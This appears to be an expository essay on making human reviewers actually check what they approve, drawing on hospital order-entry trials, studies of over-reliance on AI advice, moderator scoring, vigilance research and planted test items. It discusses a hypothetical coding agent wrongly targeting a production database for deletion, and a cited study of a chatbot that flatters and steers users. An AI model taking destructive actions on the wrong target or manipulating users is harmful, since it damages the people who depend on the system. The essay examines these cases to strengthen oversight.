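| Retyping a key detail | Comparing the detail with what the reviewer intended | The reviewer copies the characters without thinking about them |
| Giving a reason | Finding grounds for the decision | The reviewer pastes the same phrase every time |
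| Waiting | Reading during the delay | The reviewer looks at something else until the button works |
| Getting a second person's agreement | Two separate judgments | Each person relies on the other to check |

Requiring a reason only for refusals pushes reviewers toward approval, and if every decision requires one, they will soon just type "looks fine". A question with a different answer each time, such as how many files a command will delete, is harder to answer from habit. If one approver catches 60% of errors, adding a second who is equally accurate and judges independently raises the joint catch rate to 84%, but it stays at 60% if the second person approves whatever the first one approved.

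More effort doesn't by itself give a reviewer a reason to look. Take the earlier model of the clerk who approves payments, with its chance of an error *p*, personal loss *L*, checking cost *K* and refusal cost *R*, and add a step that costs *A* and comes before every approval. A reviewer who approves without checking pays *A* every time. One who checks pays it only for the sound items, so checking is worthwhile when:

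*p*(*L* + *A*) > *K* + *pR*

The time a step takes adds to the value of checking only when the item is wrong. If one payment in 20 is wrong, a ten-second step adds an average of half a second per payment, and if one in 1,000 is wrong, it adds a hundredth of a second. The clerk does the step and still approves the payment without reading it. A step can have much more effect if the reviewer can't complete it without doing most of the check, because that lowers *K*.

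### Retyping a patient's identity

A doctor who opens the wrong patient's record can place an order meant for someone else. Staff rarely report these mistakes, so Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, first had to find a way to count them. They searched hospital records for cases where someone placed an order, cancelled it within ten minutes, and placed the same order for a different patient within the next ten. Of the 223 cases they checked, 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders.

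They used this measure to estimate that staff at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders and says that one in six people who placed orders had made the mistake. Estimates based on voluntary reports had been about nine cases a year at an average hospital.

The trial ran from December 2010 to June 2011 and covered 4,028 providers (doctors and others who place orders) and 901,776 ordering sessions. The researchers randomly assigned providers to three groups. The first ordered as usual. The second saw the patient's name, gender and age when opening the order screen and had to click once to confirm them. The third had to type the patient's initials, gender and age to unlock the order screen.

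The single click cut the odds of a cancelled and re-placed order by 16%, and retyping cut them by 40%. With so many sessions, neither result is likely to be due to chance, though the click could plausibly have cut the odds by as little as 2%.

The true effect on wrong-patient orders may be larger, because about 24 of every 100 events were not wrong-patient orders. If retyping didn't affect those 24, it cut the real errors by more than half, from 76 to 36. But the measure counts only mistakes that the provider noticed and fixed within minutes. Unnoticed errors are more dangerous, and the trial can't show directly how many of those retyping prevented.

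The retyping study also can't separate the effect of typing from the effect of taking more time, since retyping added 6.6 seconds to a session. Two other hospital projects help separate the two. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) studied five emergency departments that introduced a box in which the provider had to confirm the patient's identity, with a button that did not work for the first 2.5 seconds. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes an eight-week project in which staff typed the patient's initials and birth year.

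| Step | Fall in cancelled and re-placed orders | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| One click to confirm | 16% | One click |
| Typing initials, gender and age | 40% | 6.6 seconds |
| Confirming after a forced delay | 30%, and 24.8% after two years | 4.2 seconds |
| Typing initials and birth year | 35% | 6.2 seconds, or 4.0 with practice |

The forced delay had most of the effect that typing did. Staff in the eight-week project said they realized they had the wrong patient before they typed anything, so the benefit may have come from the locked screen, which made them stop and read. However, only Adelman and colleagues assigned people at random, and differences between the hospitals could easily account for a gap of five or ten percentage points.

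The two-year figure is the best evidence here about habituation. Providers must have seen the box thousands of times, yet it kept about five-sixths of its effect, whereas the students who saw unchanging app warnings became much less careful within three weeks. The difference may be due to how little effort the check takes. A doctor already knows which patient they mean to treat, so once they have read the name on the screen, comparing the two takes a fraction of a second, and *K* in the model is close to zero. Judging whether an app's permissions are acceptable takes longer.

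But Green and colleagues calculated that these small delays added up to 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each error prevented, or nearly 1,300 boxes at 4.2 seconds each. A summary by the medical publisher NEJM puts the delay at 2.1 minutes per doctor per shift. That seems worthwhile to avoid giving someone another patient's medicine, but doctors would have corrected many of these errors within minutes anyway.

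Sometimes a designer can get the same benefit without adding a step. Hospitals used to register newborns under names such as "Babygirl Jackson", so many babies in a ward had similar names. According to Columbia University, Adelman's group had a 50-bed neonatal unit add the mother's first name, so "Babygirl Jackson" became "Wendysgirl Jackson". The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, nearly as much as with retyping, and placing an order took no longer. This was a before-and-after comparison in a single unit, so it is weaker evidence than the trial.

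### A block that delayed treatment

Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause serious bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Brian Strom, who led a trial on the problem at two Philadelphia hospitals, told Penn Medicine that this was one of very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter". That made it a good candidate for a strong warning.

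In the trial, published in 2010, Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to the hospitals' usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist warned the prescriber, or to a "nearly hard stop". The nearly hard stop blocked an order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs, whereas a full hard stop allows no exceptions.

The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. With the block, 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) were successful, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) without it. The hospitals' ethics board had at first refused to allow the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be wrong.

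After six months, the same board stopped the trial. Four patients in the group with the block had waited for a drug they needed right away, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four was harmed.

The success measure misses this drawback because it counts every abandoned order as a good outcome. Some patients, including some with HIV, need both drugs, and about 300 a year at these hospitals received them together. The block made clinicians more willing to abandon an order, but the trial doesn't show that it made them better at judging which orders to abandon.

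By a rough calculation, if clinicians facing the block had behaved like the control group, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. The block therefore led to about 85 extra dropped orders and four known delays, or one delay for every 21 extra dropped orders. Judging whether it did more good than harm would require knowing how many of the other 81 patients would have bled and how many could safely have taken both drugs under supervision.

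Clinicians could get around the block, and they reordered the drug within ten minutes after 83 of the 194 alerts. But this evidently didn't protect everyone who needed an exception. A prescriber may have given up on the order, or meant to return to it later and been called away. Penn went back to having a pharmacist phone the prescriber. A phone call is also an extra step, but the pharmacist can hear the reason and agree to it immediately.

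### Thinking before taking an AI's advice

Unlike doctors checking a patient's name, people who use AI advice often don't know the right answer before they look, so the extra step has to get them to work out their own answer.

Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. A simulated AI gave suggestions, each with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavor. It was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

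Some participants saw the suggestion at once, either with the explanation alone or with an added note when the AI was unsure. Others faced one of three forcing steps: clicking to see the suggestion, giving their own answer first and then revising it, or waiting 30 seconds with a message that the AI was processing the image. A comparison group had no AI. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient.

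| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The AI's wrong suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points when shown immediately. The forcing steps reduced that loss by 19 points. The three steps worked about equally well, although the groups were too small to rule out a difference. On the harder measure, which also required people to choose the best replacement, the forcing steps raised accuracy on the AI's errors from 3% to 9%. However, the drop in the share of people who followed the AI could have been due to chance.

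Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point gain on those should have raised the total by nearly five points. The published averages imply that people lost most of this on the other questions, where their accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67%. The trade is worthwhile if a wrong approval does much more damage than a wrong refusal. But when an AI is wrong only once in a hundred cases, the five-point loss applies to 99 cases and the 19-point gain to one, so a wrong approval has to be very harmful to justify the trade.

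Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study gave the forcing designs and the simpler ones similar average ratings, although correlations in the data support the paper's claim that people liked the most effective designs least. On a scale from 1 to 5, the forcing designs averaged 2.95 for complexity and the simpler ones 2.64. Participants found the task no more difficult with the forcing designs, and their trust and preference were only slightly lower, by margins that chance could explain.

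The researchers also compared participants by "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who made the best overall choice from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers, though the rise among low scorers could be chance. The researchers concluded that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think, and warned that it could widen the gap between users.

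That conclusion seems too strong. High scorers improved from 8% to 29% at picking out the ingredient, and low scorers improved nearly as much, from 9% to 26%. High scorers also followed wrong suggestions more often to begin with, 77% of the time compared with 50%. The groups differed more clearly in their attitudes, since high scorers trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones, while low scorers didn't mind them.

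### Results from 2026

Newer experiments have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. Three of the plans contained an error, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, a control group only clicked "Proceed". The others had to identify an assumption behind one of the plan's steps, say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed, or do both.

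None of the questions was clearly better than the "Proceed" button at stopping people from accepting faulty work. People who named assumptions accepted significantly less faulty work than people who answered the "what if" question, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend assumption questions on that basis. But participants found the "what if" question more helpful. The assumptions group was also the most accurate in the raw figures, but its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the control group in a statistical model that adjusts for the tasks and for differences between people.

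Dropouts also left the groups at different sizes, with 45 people in the assumptions group and 60 in the control group. If the least patient people left when they saw the questions, those who stayed may have been more careful from the start. The safest reading is that the experiment doesn't show a benefit.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing as a defense against manipulation. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, favored a brand or otherwise steered their choices. A cartoon dog on the screen warned some participants when a separate AI detected manipulation.

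| | Share of steered recommendations that people followed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning at the time | 53.7% |
| Warning at the time, with a required written reply | 63.0% |

The plain warning clearly helped. The version that also required a reply did not differ reliably from either of the others, but with only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The trip was also imaginary, so participants had nothing at stake. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a reply takes attention away from the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention. They also cite a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

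The tasks differ too much for these results to overturn the finding of Buçinca and colleagues, but they suggest that not every pause for thought reduces over-reliance. In most of the evidence, the steps that worked directed people to something they could compare with the proposed action, such as a patient's name or an answer they had already formed, while the steps that failed in 2026 called for general reflection, which a person could do sensibly without examining the error. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, participants chose which step of the plan to examine, and it didn't have to be the faulty one. Security dialogs offer some support for this explanation. Some of the attention-drawing dialog boxes that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues designed also blocked the risky option for a time, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that this made an informed decision two to three times as likely.

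### Deleting a production database

Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete `shop-test`, an old copy of a database, but the agent has connected to `shop-live`, the production database that the company and its customers are using. The approval prompt shows the command, with the name `shop-live` somewhere in it, and an "Approve" button. The developer has approved 50 harmless commands that day, and the button looks the same as it did for those.

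In a second design, the developer sees the database's name and has to retype it. In a third, the developer has to answer "Which database do you want to delete?" before seeing the agent's command, and the deletion goes ahead only if the answer matches the command's real target.

| What has gone wrong | "Approve" button | Retype the name shown | Name the target first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the wrong database | The developer has to notice one word | The developer has to notice while typing it | The software detects the mismatch |
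| The developer believes `shop-live` is the old copy | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| The target is right, but it has no backup | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Retyping probably helps, but not enough for an action that no one can undo. The one-click check in Adelman and colleagues' trial is the closest equivalent to an "Approve" button that displays the target. Retyping lowered the odds of an error by 29% compared with that click (0.60 / 0.84 = 0.71). If the same ratio held for databases, there would be 71 wrong deletions with retyping for every 100 with the button. The real figure could be quite different, since none of these experiments tested an agent's deletion prompt, and a developer can paste the name without reading it.

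Naming the target first is stronger because it doesn't rely on the developer to spot the difference. The developer types the intended target and the software compares it with the actual one, as reliably on the five-hundredth prompt as on the first. This works only if the developer answers from their own knowledge. If the agent has just written "I'll now remove `shop-live`" in the conversation, the developer may copy that name, and the two will match even if the agent chose the wrong target. The software must also read the actual target from the database connection, because the agent's description could contain the same mistake as its command.

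For the last two rows of the table, the prompt needs to show evidence about the target. It could show that `shop-live` received 340 orders in the past hour and that its latest backup is nine days old. A developer who thought it was an abandoned copy would then have good reason to stop. Clearer names would also help, as on the neonatal ward, because `shop-live` and `shop-test` are easier to tell apart than `shopdb-02` and `shopdb-03`.

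Mitchell and colleagues recommend "strategic points of friction" in agents' interfaces, and a database deletion is an obvious place for one. Asking the same question before every command would be a mistake, because 50 prompts in a session, at 6.6 seconds each, would take five and a half minutes, and the developer would soon type names as automatically as they now click.

A company could also block a deletion until a colleague agrees to it. A block is easier to justify here than in Strom's trial, because keeping a database for an extra day seldom hurts anyone, while a patient may not be able to wait a day for an antibiotic. But a developer sometimes has to delete leaked customer records quickly, so the colleague must be able to answer within minutes.

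## Points, badges and speed targets

A forced step takes reviewers' time but gives them little reason to look for errors. A reward can give them one, but an employer who can't check every decision has to base the reward on something easy to count, such as the number of items a person finishes. Reviewers then have an incentive to raise that number, even if they don't catch more errors.

Take an invented queue in which 2% of items are bad. A reviewer who checks each item properly gets through 100 an hour, catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly refuses 1% of the sound ones. A reviewer who reads nothing can click through 1,000 an hour, either approving them all or refusing them all. The table compares three ways of scoring them:

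- One point for each finished item.
- One point for each decision that matches the majority of other reviewers, and minus one for each that doesn't. The majority here is always right.
- 40 points for each bad item caught, once a supervisor has confirmed it, and minus one for each sound item refused.

| Average points per hour | Per item | Agreement with majority | Confirmed catches |
|---|---|---|---|
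| Approve everything unread | 1,000 | 960 | 0 |
| Refuse everything unread | 1,000 | −960 | −180 |
| Check each item | 100 | 97 | 63 |

Reviewers paid per item earn more by approving items without reading them. Paying them to agree with the majority is hardly better, because most items are sound and the majority approves them. Even if the employer scored the percentage of decisions that match the majority instead of the number, approving everything would score 98.0% and careful checking 98.6%. If most other reviewers also approve without reading, a careful reviewer loses a point for every error they catch.

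Awarding points for confirmed catches makes checking the best of these three strategies, and the supervisor has to examine only the two or three items an hour that a careful reviewer refuses. But if a catch earned more than 49 points, a reviewer could make a net gain in points by refusing everything.

This rule also does not penalize misses. Someone who skims 300 items an hour and catches 40% of the bad ones earns 93 points, while the careful reviewer earns 63. That may be acceptable if nobody would otherwise look at most of the queue. If every item matters, the employer could deduct 40 points per miss, which would leave the careful reviewer with 47 points an hour and the skimmer with −51. But the employer would then have to know about the misses, which usually means planting known errors among the real items.

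### Badges on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, relies on volunteers to check one another's posts. *Improved Reviewing* (2011), the company's blog post introducing a review section on Stack Overflow, its largest site, says that "janitorial work can be boring" and presents the section as a way to make it more fun. Users could track their progress toward a Reviewer badge. They first had to earn an editing badge, because the company wanted at least two people who were good at editing to see every post.

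The company therefore selected reviewers for skill but rewarded them for quantity. Users later complained about "robo-reviewers", who approved everything or always chose "No Action Needed" to get through the queue quickly. The site added hidden tests called review audits, which showed reviewers posts the software had already classed as good or bad. Reviewers who failed several audits could temporarily lose the right to review.

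The audits drew complaints too. The software picked the test posts automatically, so some had no clear right answer. Others were easy to recognize, and a reviewer who can spot the tests can pass them without reading anything else. One user noticed that tests of suggested edits took several seconds to load and contained nonsense phrases, and described rejecting them almost mechanically.

Another user proposed that only reviews leading to some action should count toward a badge. Reviewers could then no longer earn the badge by clicking "No Action Needed" on everything, but they would also get no credit for correctly leaving a good post alone. Someone who wanted the badge would have a reason to edit or vote down posts that were fine.

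The complaints don't measure how many bad posts reviewers approved before or after the site introduced badges. The audits suggest that the site's operators considered careless approval a problem, but badges may not have been the main cause, since developers also approve prompts without reading them and earn no badges for doing so.

### Players as jurors

In May 2011, Riot Games, the maker of the online game League of Legends, began asking experienced players to judge harassment reports in a system called the Tribunal. Jurors read chat logs and match statistics, then voted to punish or pardon the accused. Those who voted with the majority earned "Influence points", according to MMOHuts' *League of Legends introduces the Tribunal* (2011), and Riot's staff would check that the judgments were fair. The points could buy new characters and equipment, as PC Gamer's *Riot Games hopes tribunal system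 will clean up League of Legends community* explains.

KitGuru's *Less than 10 per cent of LoL tribunal cases end in pardon* reports one player's count of verdicts, in which fewer than 10% of cases ended in pardon. If that count is representative, a juror who always voted to punish, without opening the chat log, would have matched the majority more than 90% of the time. Jurors may not have done this. The Tribunal's cases came from other players' complaints, so the pardon rate may be low because most of the accused deserved punishment.

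Agreement with the majority is also a more sensible standard for the Tribunal than for the invented queue. *Governance in League of Legends* (Kou and Nardi, 2014) describes the Tribunal as a way of using players' own norms to identify disruptive behavior. The majority's opinion partly determines whether a remark goes too far for that community, but it has no bearing on whether a command will delete a database.

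According to Riot's own figures, reported in Ten Ton Hammer's *League of Legends Reveals Tribunal Statistics to Punish or Pardon Reported Players* (2011), jurors had cast about 16 million votes by December of that year and punished 1.4% of players. Half of those punished had improved their behavior. That improvement is weak evidence that the verdicts were right, because many people punished after a bad day would have behaved better the next day anyway. Riot's Jeffrey Lin later attributed 87% of bad behavior to ordinary players "just having a bad day here or there", according to SiliconANGLE's *How League of Legends fights player abuse with machine learning* (2015).

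Riot later used roughly 100 million Tribunal votes for machine learning, so any habit of voting to punish would have carried over into the training data.

Valve, another game company, built a similar system, called Overwatch, for suspected cheats in the shooting game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. Experienced players watched eight rounds from an anonymous suspect's viewpoint and decided whether the evidence was "beyond a reasonable doubt". Reviewers gained points for agreeing with the vast majority and lost points for disagreeing, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *CS:GO*. Those with higher scores received more experience points for their own game profiles, a reward that the Counter-Strike Wiki dates to June 2015.

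While Overwatch was still in beta, Valve also tested its jurors by mixing recordings of professional players, whose skill might look like cheating, into their cases. Jurors correctly dismissed every test case, as PCGamesN's *Counter-Strike* reports, and found evidence of disruptive behavior in 90% of the real cases that had drawn many complaints. The tests are good evidence that jurors rarely convicted innocent players. But they can't show how many cheaters the jurors missed, because the right answer to every test case was to dismiss it. They also can't show how the experience-point reward affected verdicts, because Valve introduced it later.

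By 2018, a neural network called VACnet was sending cases to Overwatch alongside those reported by players. In PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*, Valve programmer John McDonald says that jurors convicted in 15% to 30% of the cases from players and 80% to 95% of those from VACnet. These rates suggest that VACnet flagged cheaters more accurately than players did, assuming the verdicts were mostly right, but they don't measure the jurors' accuracy.

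The mixture may have made the scoring work better. If half the cases came from each source and jurors couldn't tell the sources apart, a juror who convicted every suspect would match the majority only 48% to 63% of the time, and one who acquitted every suspect would match it 38% to 53% of the time. Agreement scores give people much more reason to look at the evidence when guilty and innocent cases are about equally common than when 98% of the items are sound, as in the invented queue.

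Valve removed Overwatch in March 2023 and began testing a successor for Counter-Strike 2 in August 2026. Invited players now watch short suspicious moments and answer four questions, according to PCGURU's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026). *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2* (Понікарчик, 2026) reports that the verdicts help train VACnet and do not directly affect the suspect. One careless verdict therefore does less harm than before, but a mistake that most reviewers make could affect every player VACnet later evaluates.

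### Speed and accuracy targets for moderators

A paid content moderator's job may depend on a score, which makes it harder to ignore than a volunteer's badge. Some employers set a target for handling time, the average time a moderator spends on each post. They may also measure accuracy by having an auditor re-examine a sample of decisions and counting how often the auditor agrees with the moderator. Both measures can discourage careful work on hard cases.

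Suppose 90% of posts are easy and take 20 seconds each. The other 10% take four minutes, perhaps because the moderator has to work out whether someone is using a slur or quoting it to complain about it. The average is 42 seconds. If the employer sets a target of 30 seconds, which is 29% lower, and the easy posts can't go any faster, the moderator has to halve the time for the posts that most need it, from four minutes to two.

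The accuracy score does little to prevent this. Say that a careful moderator agrees with the auditor on 99% of easy posts and 70% of hard ones:

| How the moderator decides hard posts | Agreement on hard posts | Overall accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful judgment | 70% | 96.1% |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 94.1% |
| Removing them all, because the auditor removes 80% | 80% | 97.1% |

A moderator who gives up on the hard posts loses only two points. Moderators score higher by predicting the auditor's habits than by judging carefully, even if the auditor removes too many posts. A moderator who correctly leaves up a post that the auditor would wrongly remove loses points.

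Luck also has a large effect on scores from small samples. If the auditor checks 50 random decisions a week and the target is 95%, the careful moderator will miss the target in about three weeks out of ten. The moderator may then try to avoid decisions that the auditor could dispute, for instance by passing hard posts to someone else where the rules allow it.

An employer could reduce these problems by leaving hard posts out of the time target and scoring them separately. Two auditors could also judge each hard post independently. If the auditors disagree with each other, a moderator's disagreement with one of them is poor evidence that the moderator made a mistake.

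Scores can help when they closely match the errors the employer wants to prevent. When Penda Health ranked its Nairobi clinicians against their peers, the red alerts were usually right, so a clinician who wanted a better rank had a reason to fix real problems.

### Drone operators and video games

MIT News compares operating a military drone to playing a video game because the operator steers with a joystick and watches the drone's camera images on a screen. These controls may make the work feel like play, but unlike points, they don't by themselves reward any particular decision. Participants in Hart's four-hour simulation earned points for destroying hostile targets. The designers of a simulator can score such decisions fairly because they know which targets are hostile.

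Rewarding crews for real strikes would be riskier. If software proposes targets and a crew is rewarded for each confirmed hit, the crew gains by approving targets and gets nothing for correctly refusing them. The reward would make the crew more reluctant to refuse, much as the reason box did for the clerk who approved payments. A video of the strike can confirm that the weapon hit its target, but it may not show whether the target was legitimate.

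Hart attributes participants' better-than-expected concentration to a $250 gift card for the best performer, but everyone was eligible, so there was no comparison group without the prize. With 30 participants, the chance of winning was worth an average of about $8 each for four hours of attention, on top of the $125 they received for taking part. They still looked away for much of the session.

People who played video games did worse at destroying hostile targets. Hart scored this part of the mission from 0 (best) to 2, based on how many targets a person destroyed and how quickly. Gamers scored 0.518 points worse than non-gamers who spent the same amount of time working the controls. In Hart's statistical model, that gap equals the effect of spending 5.7 percentage points less of the session at the controls, which is half the average share. Hart attributes the gap to gamers being used to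 constant stimulation and coping badly with a long, quiet mission.

The result is weak evidence for that explanation. Hart tested whether gaming affected finding, tracking and destroying targets, and found an effect only for destroying them, with a *p*-value of 0.038. With three independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one result below the usual 5% threshold about 14% of the time. The mission also had only two hostile targets, and gamers may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to gaming.

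Gamers have done better in other settings. In a game-like simulation of searching for roadside bombs, people who played video games outperformed those who didn't. Hiring or rejecting drone operators because they play games would be a mistake.

Personality may matter more. Cummings told MIT News that conscientiousness was common among the top performers, but she worried that conscientious people might hesitate to fire a weapon. Some hesitation may be useful in someone who has to check whether a target is legitimate.

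### Paying people to stay alert

Rewards might still help if they keep people attentive during a long monitoring task. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a stream of photographs that changed about every 0.8 seconds. Participants had to press a button for each city but not for mountains, which made up 10% of the pictures. They started with $18 that they could lose.

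In one version, each mistaken press on a mountain cost 25 cents. In the other, participants would lose the whole $18 if they pressed for one particular mountain, which had a green outline. They didn't know when it would appear, though it always came after ten minutes. The researchers measured accuracy before that point with *d′*, which reflects how well participants could tell mountains from cities.

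The small losses improved accuracy overall but didn't stop it from falling. Compared with unpaid people in an earlier experiment, payment by small losses explained 13% of the variation in accuracy in one group and 26% in another. The effects on the decline over time were less consistent:

| Payment | Stage of the experiment | Change in *d′* per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | First task | −0.105 |
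| Small loss for each error | First task | −0.08 |
| Small loss for each error | Second task | −0.07 |
| One large loss | First task, one group | −0.105 |
| One large loss | First task, another group | −0.03 (no clear decline) |
| One large loss | Second task, three groups | −0.01, −0.003 and +0.02 (no clear decline) |

A decline of 0.08 a minute adds up to about 0.8 over ten minutes, a substantial drop for people whose average *d′* was around 3. The threat of one large loss removed the decline in all three groups that had already done a ten-minute task. In the first of these groups, the type of payment explained 24% of the variation in how quickly accuracy fell. Practice alone can't explain why the decline disappeared, because accuracy still fell among people who faced small losses in their second task.

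Esterman and colleagues suggest that people keep concentrating while enough money remains at stake. When people face a series of small losses, they have at most $9 left to lose halfway through, so daydreaming becomes relatively more attractive. When they face one large loss, the full $18 is at risk until the marked picture appears. This is evidence against the theory that vigilance declines only because people use up a limited supply of attention. But the task lasted ten minutes, which is shorter than a reviewer's shift, and one in ten pictures showed a mountain, whereas dangerous commands are rarer.

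Payment may also help more once people's attention has faded. In *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra*, it improved accuracy and speed and reduced missed responses only when vigilance was already low. In other attention experiments, a specific goal made people respond faster and reduced their decline over time. But those tasks required quick responses to simple signals, so the results don't justify a speed target for someone who has to interpret a post or a shell command.

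Game elements have done less well. In *Influence of game features on attention in adults* (Gallen, Schachtner and colleagues, 2023), 94 people did both a plain version of an attention task and a version made into a fishing game. In the plain version, participants pressed a key when a white square appeared at the top of the screen and ignored squares at the bottom. The game replaced the squares with fishing lures and added music, a story, competitors and points. Targets appeared in 78% of trials for one group and 22% for the other.

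When targets were frequent, the game made no clear difference to average performance. When targets were rare, people were slower and less accurate in the game. Both effects were moderate, at about 0.45 and 0.42 standard deviations of the differences between each person's two scores, calculated from the published statistics. The experiment compared overall performance, so it doesn't show whether the game changed how quickly attention declined. *Vigilance On The Move*, which put a watching task in a first-person video game, found that the work was still stressful and that whether performance declined depended on the task.

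Gallen and colleagues' scoring also rewarded the wrong thing. A fast correct response earned up to 500 points and a slow one as little as one, while pressing for a lure lost the player only one point. A player who wanted points therefore had almost no reason to hold back when unsure. The scoring can't explain why players were also slower, and Gallen and colleagues think the game's extra features may have distracted them.

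Some people did respond more steadily in the game than in the plain task: those with more symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of whom reported a diagnosis, and those who said they responded strongly to rewards. But both benefits appeared only when targets were frequent, and the errors a reviewer looks for are usually rare.

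## Planted errors as a test of reviewers

Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search simulated X-rays of luggage for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also prone to this "prevalence effect".

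People miss even rarer targets more often. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from a game in which players act as airport screeners. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some items may have been harder to recognize, but the detection rate closely followed the logarithm of frequency, falling by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency.

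How often each kind of target appears seems to matter more than how often targets appear overall. In Mitroff's example, up to one in a hundred mammograms shows cancer, but any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. Likewise, a developer may see a harmful command once in a thousand prompts but almost never see one that emails a customer list to a stranger.

### Criterion and sensitivity

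In the studies that Chen and Howe review, people consistently adopt a stricter criterion when targets are rare, but the results are mixed on whether sensitivity also falls. It fell among cervical cancer screeners and newly trained airport screeners, but not in Wolfe's later baggage experiments.

A stricter criterion alone could explain the whole drop in targets found, from 93% to 70%. If people wrongly flagged 3% of harmless bags when targets were common and about 0.2% when they were rare, *d′* would be the same in both conditions. The effect also works in reverse. People raised more false alarms when 98% of bags contained a target, according to an abstract that Schneier (2010) reprints in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*.

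Part of this shift is sensible, since someone who knows that targets are rare should want more evidence before reporting one. The shift becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also search less when targets are rare, looking at fewer objects in each image.

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people from missing rare targets in images, including making them answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped. The researchers showed people a long run of images, 2% of which contained a target, and interrupted it with ten short bursts in which half the images contained one. During the bursts, they told people after each answer whether it was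 right. Misses outside the bursts fell to the level usual for common targets, but false alarms rose.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports use a version of this remedy, but the idea is older than airport security screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested helping radar monitors and factory inspectors by "the insertion of artificial signals interspersed amongst the real ones".

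The airport system is called threat image projection, or TIP. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works:

1. Software overlays a prerecorded X-ray of a bomb, gun or knife on the image of a passenger's real bag, at a random position. Airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags.
2. The screener, who knows that such tests happen but not when, presses a button if something looks suspicious.
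3. A message immediately tells the screener whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag.
4. The system records a hit or a miss, and the airport calculates each screener's hit rate, often every six months.

European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold.

Real bombs are too rare to show whether TIP helps screeners find them, so Buser and colleagues compared TIP scores at a European airport with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had about 46% higher odds of passing a covert test, equivalent to a pass rate of about 85% rather than 79%.

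TIP scores can therefore help identify the better screeners, but they overstate how much screeners catch, because hit rates were higher for the fakes than for the smuggled items. The comparison also can't show that TIP improved detection, since all the screeners worked with it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports that had adopted TIP detected more threats than those that hadn't, but the adopters may have differed in other ways.

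### Do planted targets help people find real ones?

Becker and colleagues tested planted targets directly, in a much simpler task. Students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, and one display in ten contained a T. Students found a larger share of these ordinary targets when the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary displays and gave feedback after each extra one. False alarms stayed near 1%.

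In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain this result.

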